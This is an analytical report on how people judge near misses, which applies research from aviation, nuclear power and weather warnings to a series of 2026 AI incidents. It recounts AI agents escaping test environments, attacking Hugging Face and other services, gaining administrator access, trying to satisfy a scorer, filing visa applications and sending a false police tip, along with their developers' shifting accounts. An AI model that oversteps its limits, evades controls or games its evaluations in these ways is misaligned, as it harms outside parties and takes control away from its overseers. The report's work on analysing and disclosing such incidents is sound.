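Airlines are a useful test because they pay unusually close attention to near misses. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data on US carriers from 1990 to 2007 to study whether that attention makes them safer. An airline's safety improved after accidents, both its own and other airlines', according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Near misses led to improvement only when the event fell into a recognised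 category and people knew that events in that category had caused accidents before, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*.

Airlines learn from near misses, but mostly about dangers that have already hurt someone. This is a serious limitation because one of the main reasons to collect near misses is to discover a danger before it causes an accident.

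Madsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with Southwest Airlines Flight 1455. On 5 March 2000, its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a fairly short runway at Burbank, California. The aircraft crashed through a metal fence and crossed a street before stopping near a petrol station. Pilots had made risky landings like this before without an accident. The investigators thought that this one would probably not have ended in an accident on a longer runway, in which case it would have seemed like further evidence that the approach worked.

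### Is the reassurance a mistake?

Some reassurance is justified when a designed barrier holds, as with the invented agent's blocked transfer, but not when luck decides the outcome, as with its mistyped one. Dillon and Tinsley study events in which chance averted the failure. In a summary quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Tinsley and colleagues conclude that people who see such events as disasters that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger".

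But a participant can't be certain that an escape was due to luck. A rover that keeps surviving storms may be tougher than its designers thought. Suppose it has survived three storms unharmed, and a participant trusts the 40 per cent figure about as much as a record of ten storms, four of which wrecked a wheel. Adding the three harmless storms gives 4 damaging storms in 13, or about 31 per cent. Someone prepared to drive at any risk below 35 per cent would have been right to wait before those three storms, but would be right to drive now. A participant who trusted the figure as much as a record of 1,000 storms should hardly change it.

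If many participants were close to the point at which driving seemed worthwhile, a small difference in belief would change many decisions. The gap between 75 and 13 per cent therefore doesn't show that the groups had very different beliefs.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants had updated in this way, and concluded that they perceived less risk but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If participants still believed the 40 per cent figure, updating can't explain their choices. However, someone who has just read "40 per cent" may repeat the number without fully believing it. Sundali and colleagues describe the same research as showing that managers judged a future failure less probable than it really was. If that is correct, the effect involves beliefs as well as feelings.

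The hurricane experiments have a similar weakness. The description of a vulnerable near miss often includes a fact that the description of a resilient one lacks, such as visible damage nearby. Someone who reads that the last storm brought down a tree has learned something about storms, and could reasonably take more precautions than someone who reads only that the house was fine. The experiments therefore don't separate the effects of wording and information.

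The project manager story is better evidence of bias, because people praised the same decisions more or less depending on where the sun was, and learning about an uncertain risk can't justify that difference. The other experiments make it likely that people relax too much after a lucky escape, but they don't show how much of the relaxation is unjustified.

Even with real data, experts can be unsure whether near misses are a sign of danger or of safe operation. Georgetown University's article describes a month of monitoring at four US airports, during which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway. Aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in 253,360 interactions at Atlanta (about 8 per 100,000) and 5 times in 16,433 at Memphis (about 30 per 100,000). Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta's close calls mean that it is at greater risk of a collision, or that its staff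 are good at keeping aircraft close together safely. The same question applies to Memphis, and investigators can't answer it from the counts alone. They would have to look at what prevented each collision.

### Three Mile Island and the alarm after a contained accident

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. Operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency water supply. About half the core melted. The reactor vessel and the building around it kept nearly all the radioactive material inside, and nobody died.

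The incident was contained, but it did not reassure the public. Sandman, who worked on the crisis, recalls that people saw it as a serious accident because it was so vivid and frightening. The nuclear industry saw it as a false alarm that proved how safe its plants were. Sandman suspects that most safety professionals would call it a near miss.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic used the Three Mile Island accident to explain why the number of deaths is a poor guide to how people react. He argued that people treat an accident as a signal of what may come next. A train crash can kill many people without causing much wider disturbance, because trains are familiar and people think they understand what can go wrong. But a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can have enormous consequences if people see it as a sign that worse accidents will follow. After Three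 Mile Island, the consequences included stricter regulation, higher costs and greater opposition to nuclear power.

Slovic's signal value resembles a likelihood ratio, since both concern what an event implies about the future. They can differ because a dramatic event may frighten people but reveal little, while a dull one, such as corrosion in a reactor's lid, may reveal a great deal.

The alarm about Three Mile Island was reasonable. The accident was evidence that operators could badly misread a reactor in trouble, and that a containment building could limit the consequences. People who had believed that a core would almost never melt had more to learn from the operators' errors than from the building's success. The industry could fairly point out that the building had worked, but one success is weak evidence that such buildings will always work.

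### When does each reaction occur?

Sandman suggests that people's reactions depend on whether they think they already know how often a close call turns into an accident. Suppose a safety manager knows that 1 near miss in 50 at a chemical plant ends in an explosion. Ten extra near misses then mean 0.2 extra explosions on average, so each one is a warning. A new employee who doesn't know the ratio, and hears about 200 near misses and no explosion, can reasonably infer that fewer than about 1 in 70 ends in one. The same report can therefore alarm the manager and reassure the employee without either making a mistake.

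The airline study fits this hypothesis quite well, because airlines were more likely to learn from near misses of a type they knew had caused accidents. The rover experiment fits badly, since participants knew the chance of wheel failure and the earlier escapes still reassured them. Perhaps reading a number in an experiment doesn't convince people as much as years of experience convince a safety manager. The 142 pilots are also hard to explain, because they presumably knew that flying into bad weather kills people.

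Sandman had found no study that tested the hypothesis directly, and he treats vivid events such as Three Mile Island as exceptions. Slovic's account helps explain why. Few members of the public in 1979 could have known how often a damaged core leads to disaster, so on Sandman's reasoning alone the outcome should have reassured them. Instead, they seem to have learned mainly that an accident they had thought nearly impossible could happen.

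Knowing the ratio doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Sandman thinks that safety professionals are prone to one form of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of near misses makes an accident "overdue". They are also subject to hindsight bias. After a tank explodes, investigators look for earlier near misses at that tank and almost always find some. To know whether these were meaningful warnings, they would have to check whether tanks that never exploded had just as many.

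The ratio of near misses to accidents can also change. Sandman points out that nurses often break infection-control rules without anybody becoming infected, and that they may conclude that such lapses are usually harmless. That conclusion was dangerous when applied to Ebola, which infected two nurses at a Dallas hospital in 2014.

### Do these findings apply to AI incidents?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people find AI near misses reassuring. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used a method that could be adapted to test this. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about an invented AI tool. Some read only about how somebody was using the tool, and others also read about how it failed. Those who hadn't read about a failure described something that might go wrong and estimated how likely it was. The survey measured whether people foresee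 failures and did not include close calls.

According to the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that warnings of an AI apocalypse did not stop people from worrying about AI's present harms. This makes it less likely that alarming accounts of AI crowd out other concerns, but the study did not examine how people react when an incident ends harmlessly.

The existing theories give opposite predictions about how people would react to harmless escapes by AI agents. Nobody knows how often an escape would lead to a catastrophe, so on Sandman's hypothesis a series of harmless ones should be reassuring. AI is also unfamiliar, and many people feel they don't understand it, so on Slovic's account even one harmless escape could be alarming.

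An experiment could help settle this by giving three groups the same facts about an AI agent and the number of times it has run. One group would also read that a filter had blocked an escape, a second that the agent had got past the filter but mistyped an address, and a third would read nothing about an escape. Researchers could ask participants how likely they think a harmful escape is, how worried they feel, and whether they would let the agent keep running. If the second group gave the same probability as the third but was more willing to let the agent continue, this would support Dillon and Tinsley's distinction between calculated and felt risk.

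## What did labs and governments say about contained AI incidents, and what did people conclude?

Most people know the AI incidents of 2026 only from what companies and officials have said, and those accounts changed within weeks. OpenAI first described the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a feat of hacking, and later as a failure to control its own agents. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its models' behaviour after six weeks.

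### OpenAI's account, from "unprecedented" to "warning shot"

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted its part in the attack in a post headed "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The heading omitted that OpenAI's models were the attackers, but OpenAI explained this in the text, where it called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It described the test environment as "highly isolated" and wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

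OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face and contacted the company. The sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is less flattering to OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found while investigating a problem on its own network. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

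The first post left a lot out, and by 24 July Fortune (2026) was reporting that AI executives wanted more detail. On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points. It named the software the agents had escaped through and disclosed that they had also got into four accounts on four other services. It said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The next day, it announced that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping to check its findings, and that METR and Redwood Research would publish their own findings.

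One of OpenAI's seven points, that "no models planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, was accurate but easy to misread. The internal prototype was not planned for upcoming release, but the other model OpenAI had named, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, took the point to mean that none of the models involved were intended for the public. OpenAI later explained that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset.

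By 26 August, OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot". It defined this as evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It now described the models' behaviour as misaligned, admitted that staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, and wrote that the incident should never have happened. It also disclosed that between 13 and 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

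The August account also complicated the claim that the models were simply looking for solutions, since many already had one and were trying to satisfy the scorer. One day after finding out that its models were responsible, OpenAI had written that "all evidence" supported its first explanation.

### Hugging Face's account

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to an "adversary" and a "campaign", while OpenAI later described an incident during an evaluation. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and knew that the attacker had reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. It had found no tampering with its public models, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*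 argues that this was the right level of certainty for a first notice.

Hugging Face followed this with a technical report on 27 July, which made the attack look more extensive but less malicious. The agents had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the report, pointed out that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was test solutions in five datasets.

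Hugging Face then corrected the report's descriptions of the datasets and the length of the attack. It also clarified that the agents had not compromised Modal, a cloud company that some early coverage had listed as a victim. The agents had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured.

Hugging Face also had its own interests. It hosts open AI models, and in its first notice it advised defenders to keep a capable model they can run themselves. It gave this advice because the safety guardrails on commercial models had blocked its analysis of the attack. For OpenAI's July post, Hugging Face's chief executive contributed a quotation about the need for broad access to AI.

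### How Anthropic revised its explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three test incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools. Anthropic said its case differed from OpenAI's because the company had found the incidents through its own review, its models had used an open internet connection instead of breaking out, and the newest of the three models had stopped after identifying its target as real. The company expressed "cautious optimism" but warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases.

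A month later, on 31 August, Anthropic attributed the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. TechSpot called the wording "corpo-speak".

On 9 September, Anthropic went further and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Those claims had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, which Anthropic's experiments had since given it reason to doubt. The reruns also suggested that the newest model might have stopped by luck, which weakened the most reassuring comparison in the July post.

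OpenAI and Anthropic made similar mistakes in their first accounts. Each gave a fairly innocent explanation for its models' behavior before testing that explanation. At that stage, it was much easier to establish what the models had done than why they had done it.

Two more developers confirmed incidents later that summer. In an August headline, CNN reported that a Meta model had "also" hacked another company, presenting the case as part of a series. In September, *The Indian Express* described Google's case as the first known breakout by the company's AI.

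### How long did disclosure take?

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected party knew | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 19 July, and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 13 July, from its own monitoring | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three test incidents | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
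| Anthropic's fourth test incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Visa applications by Anthropic's agents | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| False murder tip by an Anthropic model | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

In all of Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before the company noticed the incident. The false tip took 83 days to become public. Anthropic took 72 days to discover it, nine more to tell the police and two more to publish.

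The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the police department's complaint that the delay in detecting and reporting the tip was "unacceptable". The complaint is mainly about monitoring, but the nine-day delay after discovery also deserves an explanation. In July, Anthropic had begun telling the affected organisations three days after identifying its first incidents.

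### One disclosure, several descriptions

People described the events in Anthropic's October disclosure in very different terms. Anthropic wrote that they had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the White House's AI task force, which called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It also cites a State Department official who said that nobody had processed the visa applications and that the agents had not compromised or hacked the department's systems. The police said their safeguards had limited the effect of the false tip, but that it was just as serious for an AI to pose as someone with knowledge of a murder.

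These statements are compatible because they are about different things. Anthropic described how much harm had followed, and the State Department addressed whether its computers were secure. The task force and the police objected to what the models had done, which can be wrong even if no harm follows, just as a form can be fraudulent even if nobody reads it.

Headlines tended to use the most alarming of these descriptions. Curi and colleagues called the events "breaches" in their headline, although the State Department had denied any breach of its systems. Moon's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, fits an attempt to exploit a software flaw much better than it fits the visa forms. Anthropic had withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That was a reasonable precaution,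 but it made such headlines harder to check.

A story by the news agency AFP, carried by The Straits Times, listed the White House among the organisations affected, which made the incidents sound much worse. AFP apparently misread Anthropic's account, which said that the company had briefed the White House about the cases.

### What governments said

The US government's tone on AI changed more than its position on regulation. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 9 October, the new task force told AI companies that reporting and repairing incidents was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delay. Curi and colleagues write that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary, at least in name. Gold (2026) called the demand a rare effort to exert more power over the companies in *Trump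 AI directive sparks questions*.

The two statements don't strictly conflict. The president dismissed the idea that AI could cause extinction, while the task force complained about misuse of government websites. An official can believe AI won't cause extinction and still want to know who is filing false visa applications. The task force also promised in the same statement that America would lead the world in AI.

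The incidents seem to have persuaded the Trump administration that it needed to hear about such events, but not that it needed strict rules for AI. Reuters reported in early November that Trump didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation".

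On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the limits of a hacking exercise that the institute itself had run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. Internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time, but no longer is.

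The British institute's wording also became more serious. In August, it referred to "unsanctioned agent behaviour", which describes what happened without explaining it. In a second report, published on 23 October, it referred to "alignment failures".

### Did the companies play the incidents down?

Critics say the companies have minimised what happened. One forum post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, accuses OpenAI of disclosing information only when outsiders force it to. OpenAI admitted its role in the attack only after Hugging Face had gone public, and it took a month to tell the Australian government about another breach. The companies can also influence when others speak. Irregular, which built the exercises in Anthropic's test incidents, said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had waited for its customers to comment publicly before publishing its own report.

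However, OpenAI and Anthropic have volunteered a good deal of information. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI described a separate case, in which a model had escaped from a sandbox and posted to GitHub, the day before it admitted the Hugging Face attack. The organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for longer. Both companies also published corrections that made them look worse.

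Both corrections showed that the companies' first accounts were too optimistic, which modestly supports the critics. If an honest first account were equally likely to prove too optimistic or too pessimistic, there would be a 1 in 4 chance of this happening. If companies always lean towards optimism, it was certain to happen, so the likelihood ratio is 4.

Readers should expect the known extent of an incident to grow after the first announcement, even if the company is candid. An investigation that starts with one known victim can find more victims but can hardly find fewer. Hugging Face had no reason to minimise what OpenAI's agents had done, yet its first notice covered less than its later report.

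This doesn't excuse the optimistic explanations of the models' motives, which neither company had to offer in its first post. Anthropic said its September correction was needed partly because it had wanted to disclose quickly, but it could have published the facts just as quickly without saying what the models believed.

### Did they exaggerate to advertise their models?

The opposite criticism is that the companies were boasting. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who mockingly paraphrased Anthropic's disclosure as a claim to be better than OpenAI because it "got 3".

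OpenAI's post about an attack by its own models gives some support for this. The post included a chart of how well leading models perform in long cyber operations, and invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. A week later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to press for the quick release of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

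The word "unprecedented" also overstated how new the behaviour was, although the result was new. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found in July that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in its hacking tests, in 8 to 14 per cent of runs. In about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, the model attacked a system other than its intended target. The same article acknowledges that the incident "doubles as an advertisement" for OpenAI, but says it is important because it is the first publicly documented case of its kind.

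The best reply to this accusation is that the attack was real and expensive. Hugging Face had reported it and described the attackers' speed and skill before either company knew that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold in late August. The accusation fits Anthropic's July post even less well. Anthropic wrote that its models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex vulnerabilities, which would do little to promote the models' hacking ability.

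A company can exaggerate its models' skill and play down its failure to control them in the same announcement. Both have a commercial motive, since skilled models attract customers and control failures attract regulators and lawsuits. OpenAI's July post fits this pattern well. It highlighted "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and left out the earlier warning signs that OpenAI staff had seen, although the people who wrote it may not have known about them yet. The August account fits much less well, because it made those signs and the company's weak response central.

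### What did people conclude?

News outlets repeated OpenAI's description of the incident as "unprecedented". Straight Arrow lists a headline from the broadcaster ABC7 that quoted the word and said the technology had "acted on its own". By 22 July, Fortune (2026) was calling the incident a warning shot and asking whether it would lead to regulation. OpenAI adopted the phrase "warning shot" five weeks later.

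But people used "warning shot" for different dangers. Axios meant that hospitals, banks and utilities should prepare for attackers who use AI. OpenAI meant that developers could lose control of their own agents. The researcher Theo Bearman, whom Common Dreams quotes among those calling for stronger regulation, called the incident a "quintessential warning shot". Two readers could therefore agree that the incident was a warning but disagree about whether to repair their networks or slow down AI development.

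Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people were ready to acknowledge the implications of the attack. The columnist discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argued that little about the attack was new, and that the interesting question was why it had made such an impression on people in AI policy. If that is right, those people were reacting to a vivid example of something they already had evidence for.

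### Which reactions did the incidents cause?

Some reactions are easy to trace to a specific disclosure. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin the review that uncovered its own incidents, which it then announced. Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and some of its training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The White House task force said Anthropic's disclosure prompted its demand in October.

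Other reactions had several causes. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards both to the July incident and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents a week after the task force's statement, and Hoefer describes the guidance and the statement as part of one rapid shift in federal policy. But NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the October news may have influenced the guidance less than one would guess from its date.

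Changes in public opinion are much harder to attribute to the incidents, because other alarming news came out around the same time. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety reported a surge in public attention to AI risk that month. On 9 October, the day Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers. A poll that found more concern in mid-October than in June would have reflected all these events together.

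Neither the headlines nor the new policies show how much the incidents themselves changed what people believe. A pollster could get closer by asking the same question shortly before and shortly after a single disclosure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a specific disaster in its May and June survey, which makes the survey a useful baseline. Repeating that question would show whether people's estimates had changed, whereas reported worry about AI could rise even if nobody thought a disaster had become more likely. If the survey were repeated in autumn, researchers still couldn't separate the effect of the incidents from that of the resignations unless they could compare people who had heard about one but not the other.

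### Why more concern is not the same as better calibration

In a forum post about the Hugging Face attack, a writer at an AI safety organisation said they had previously put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5 and 15 per cent, mostly by intuition. After the attack, they came to think a serious loss of control was likely unless society responds, and they credited the incident's "vividness" for the change. One account does not show what the public thinks, but it illustrates how hard it is to judge whether a reaction is reasonable.

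The writer had learned some relevant facts, including that agents would ignore explicit instructions and that OpenAI had missed the signs. Those facts, but not vividness alone, could justify a higher estimate. The post gives no new probability, so nobody can check how much the writer's estimate changed or compare the change with the evidence.

Even when people give numerical estimates, an increase may make those estimates less accurate. Suppose the real chance of some AI disaster is 10 per cent. After an incident, one person raises their estimate from 2 to 8 per cent and another from 10 to 40 per cent. The average rises from 6 to 24 per cent, and a poll would record much greater concern. The first person is now nearly right, but the second was exactly right before and is now 30 points too high.

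Testing calibration directly requires events that happen sooner and more often than catastrophes. For example, forecasters could have estimated on 22 July how likely it was that another developer would disclose a break-in by the end of August. Anthropic disclosed one eight days later. That result would favour people who had given a high probability, but establishing calibration would take dozens of such questions, including some about events that did not happen.

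A rougher check is whether people react more strongly to more informative incidents. The White House made its strongest demand after a disclosure best known for incomplete visa forms and a tip that a website had marked as spam, not after the July attack by 700 agents. The task force did not exist until October, so it could not have responded to the earlier attack. But the demand may also have been stronger because the October incidents involved the government's own websites. That made them more embarrassing for officials, but not better evidence about the danger.

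## How can a contained incident be described so that people judge the risk correctly?

Nuclear regulators have used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) since 1990 to tell the public how serious an event was. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the scale, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009). It runs from 0, for events without safety significance, to 7, for a major accident such as Chernobyl. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Severity increases about tenfold with each level, according to *The International Nuclear Event Scale*.

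An event's level is its highest score in three areas: harm to people and the environment, radiation or radioactive material that spreads inside the site, and "defence in depth", the series of safeguards that should prevent an accident. Because of the third area, an event can score above 0 even if nobody was harmed and nothing leaked.

In July 2006, for example, a short circuit disconnected the Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden from the grid. Two of its four backup generators failed to supply power until operators connected them by hand. The reactor shut down safely, but Swedish regulators rated the event at level 2 because a single fault had disabled half of the emergency supply. The Three Mile Island accident was rated at level 5 because so much of the core melted, even though the containment building held.

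The country where an accident happens assigns its rating on the scale, as Energy Encyclopedia's *INES Scale* explains, so a government may be rating an industry it wants to protect. Early ratings are also provisional. Japan rated the Fukushima accident of 2011 at level 4, then at level 5 within a week and at level 7 a month after it began. Someone following the news could have thought the reactors were getting steadily worse, but the higher ratings mostly reflected what the authorities had since learned about the first days.

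Two other weaknesses matter more for near misses. An event that only weakened defences can't be rated above level 3, however close it came to disaster. Readers also can't tell from the number alone which area it is based on, so a level 3 can mean that a worker received a large dose of radiation or that a plant had no safeguards left.

### Severity scores for AI

AI incidents have no agreed severity scale. NIST, NSA and CISA have left severity scores for future work, and the factors they mention don't determine how to score an escape that was harmless only by luck.

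*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which incidents need an international response, sorting them into "escalate", "alert" and "discard". An incident normally has to do severe harm across borders to be escalated, but help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control qualifies immediately, even if no harm has followed. A near miss leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that other systems or countries may share.

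In a test on ten cases, the rules classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was rated 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had got in first. The rules discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

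Under the rules, assessors also group incidents that share a cause and assess them together. This would have suited OpenAI's two months of precursors, which different staff members saw one at a time. But the results depend heavily on judgement. For example, an AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues listed this under "loss of control" but gave it only an alert, so they evidently didn't consider it the kind of lost control that requires immediate escalation. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

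A public scale for AI would be more useful if it scored the harm done and the failed defences separately. The invented agent's blocked transfer and its mistyped one would both score 0 for harm, but the mistyped one would score much higher for failed defences. The two scores would still leave out propensity, because a rare escape and a frequent one would get the same rating.

### Do harmless incidents make people ignore later warnings?

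Officials sometimes fear that publicising events that end without harm will make people stop listening. Weather forecasters have the same worry, and about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

The strongest evidence for the fear that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings comes from a study of US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter. They compared the casualties from each tornado with the share of earlier warnings in the area that had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average area and a fairly bad one), tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. They controlled for other influences, but they couldn't observe whether the victims had ignored a warning.

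JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such effect when they surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they would take shelter. People didn't know that share, and thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. But surveys record what people say they do, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths. Dillon-Merrill reports in *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* that Dow and Cutter's hurricane study found no "cry wolf" effect either.

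An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn helps explain the mixed results. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare, but slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice. This supports the recommendation in *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on warnings, that every warning should include its uncertainty. The note also recommends telling the public why a false alarm or near miss happened.

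The comparison with AI is loose because a false alarm is a failed prediction, while a report that an agent got past a filter describes something that happened. The report becomes a false alarm only if somebody presents it as a sign that disaster is imminent. A company can therefore report many harmless incidents without raising false alarms, provided it doesn't attach a forecast that the evidence can't support.

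### Sandman's advice, and its limits

Sandman suggests two ways to get people to treat near misses as warnings. The first is to convince them, if it is true, that a known share of such events ends in an accident. The second is to emphasise how close the accident came and how lucky everyone was, and to play down how well people coped.

The first suggestion works for a chemical plant with decades of records, but nobody knows what share of AI escapes would end in serious harm. A company that quoted such a figure would be making it up. It can truthfully report how often its agent got past a particular barrier.

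The second suggestion suits Sandman's aim of getting people to take precautions, and it counters the false reassurance seen in the framing experiments. But if a filter stopped 11 of 12 attempts and the other failed by luck, playing down the filter would mislead people about the 11. Someone deciding whether to let the agent keep running needs to know how many attempts the filter stopped and how many failed by luck.

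Sandman also sees the danger of exaggeration. In 2019, he accused the public health establishment of being "dishonestly alarmist" about vaping and warned that this might scare people into smoking instead. Exaggerating an AI incident could have similar side effects. A hospital might abandon a useful and fairly safe tool, or a government might focus on the most frightening incident instead of the most informative one.

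### What a disclosure should contain

A reader needs enough information to judge how often the agent tries something, how often it succeeds, and what would follow if it did. That requires at least seven things:

- **What the agent attempted.** The account should describe its actions, including what it did after a step failed, and leave its motives out until somebody has tested them.
- **What stopped it.** The company should say whether this was a safeguard it had designed, somebody else's safeguard or luck.
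- **The number of runs.** The most useful figure is the number in which the agent had an opportunity to do the same thing, along with the number of attempts and of different methods.
- **The test conditions.** These include which safeguards were off and what the testers had told the agent about its surroundings.
- **The plausible harm.** This means what would probably have happened if the last barrier had failed, rather than the worst outcome anyone can imagine.
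- **What has changed.** A repair to the filter and a change to the agent are different things, and either one needs a new test.
- **What remains unknown.** This should include how many attempts the monitoring may have missed.

Dates belong in the account too, because without them a reader can't tell slow detection from slow disclosure.

Figures alone may not be enough. Dillon-Merrill argues that people evaluate the same facts differently depending on their experience of near misses, and that the accompanying story affects how they react. This is a good reason to describe the plausible harm in words. For example, "one attempt got past the filter" means little to someone who doesn't know that the folder contained working passwords.

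### Three versions of one incident

Here the invented company has found 12 attempts to send its password folder to an outside site, and two more after a repair. A reassuring announcement might read:

> During routine testing, an AI agent tried to transfer files out of a secure environment. The transfer failed, and no customer lost data. We have since strengthened our safeguards.

An alarming one could use the same log:

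> A rogue AI agent broke through our security and tried to post passwords on the internet. Only a typing error saved our customers' records. The agent has now tried to escape 14 times, and nobody knows why.

An informative one takes longer:

> In a test, an AI agent got past our filter and tried to send working passwords to a public file-sharing site. It failed only because it mistyped the address. Our filter blocked its 11 other attempts, and no data reached anyone outside the company. The 12 attempts came from 25,000 runs between 2 and 13 March in which the agent could open the folder with the passwords and had a way to send files. Ten of the blocked attempts used the same method. We had told the agent to stay inside the network but not that this was a test, and we had switched off some restrictions that our customers' versions have. If the transfer had worked, anyone who found the files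 could have opened two systems that hold customer records. We discovered the attempts on 20 March, changed the passwords and closed the gap in the filter. In 5,000 further runs, the agent tried twice more and the filter blocked both attempts. We have not changed the agent. We do not know why it makes these attempts or whether it would in ordinary use. We planted ten fake attempts in the logs and our monitors found nine, so we have probably missed some real ones. We will publish an update by 30 April.

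The reassuring version could lead readers to infer that the agent tried once and the safeguards worked. Almost everything in it is true, but "the transfer" leaves out 11 other attempts and "did not succeed" leaves out the typing error. The alarming version suggests that the agent generally gets past the filter and that the next attempt will probably expose customers' records. It omits the 13 attempts that the filter blocked and the 30,000 runs. It also presents the typing error as the last barrier, although somebody would still have had to find and use the files.

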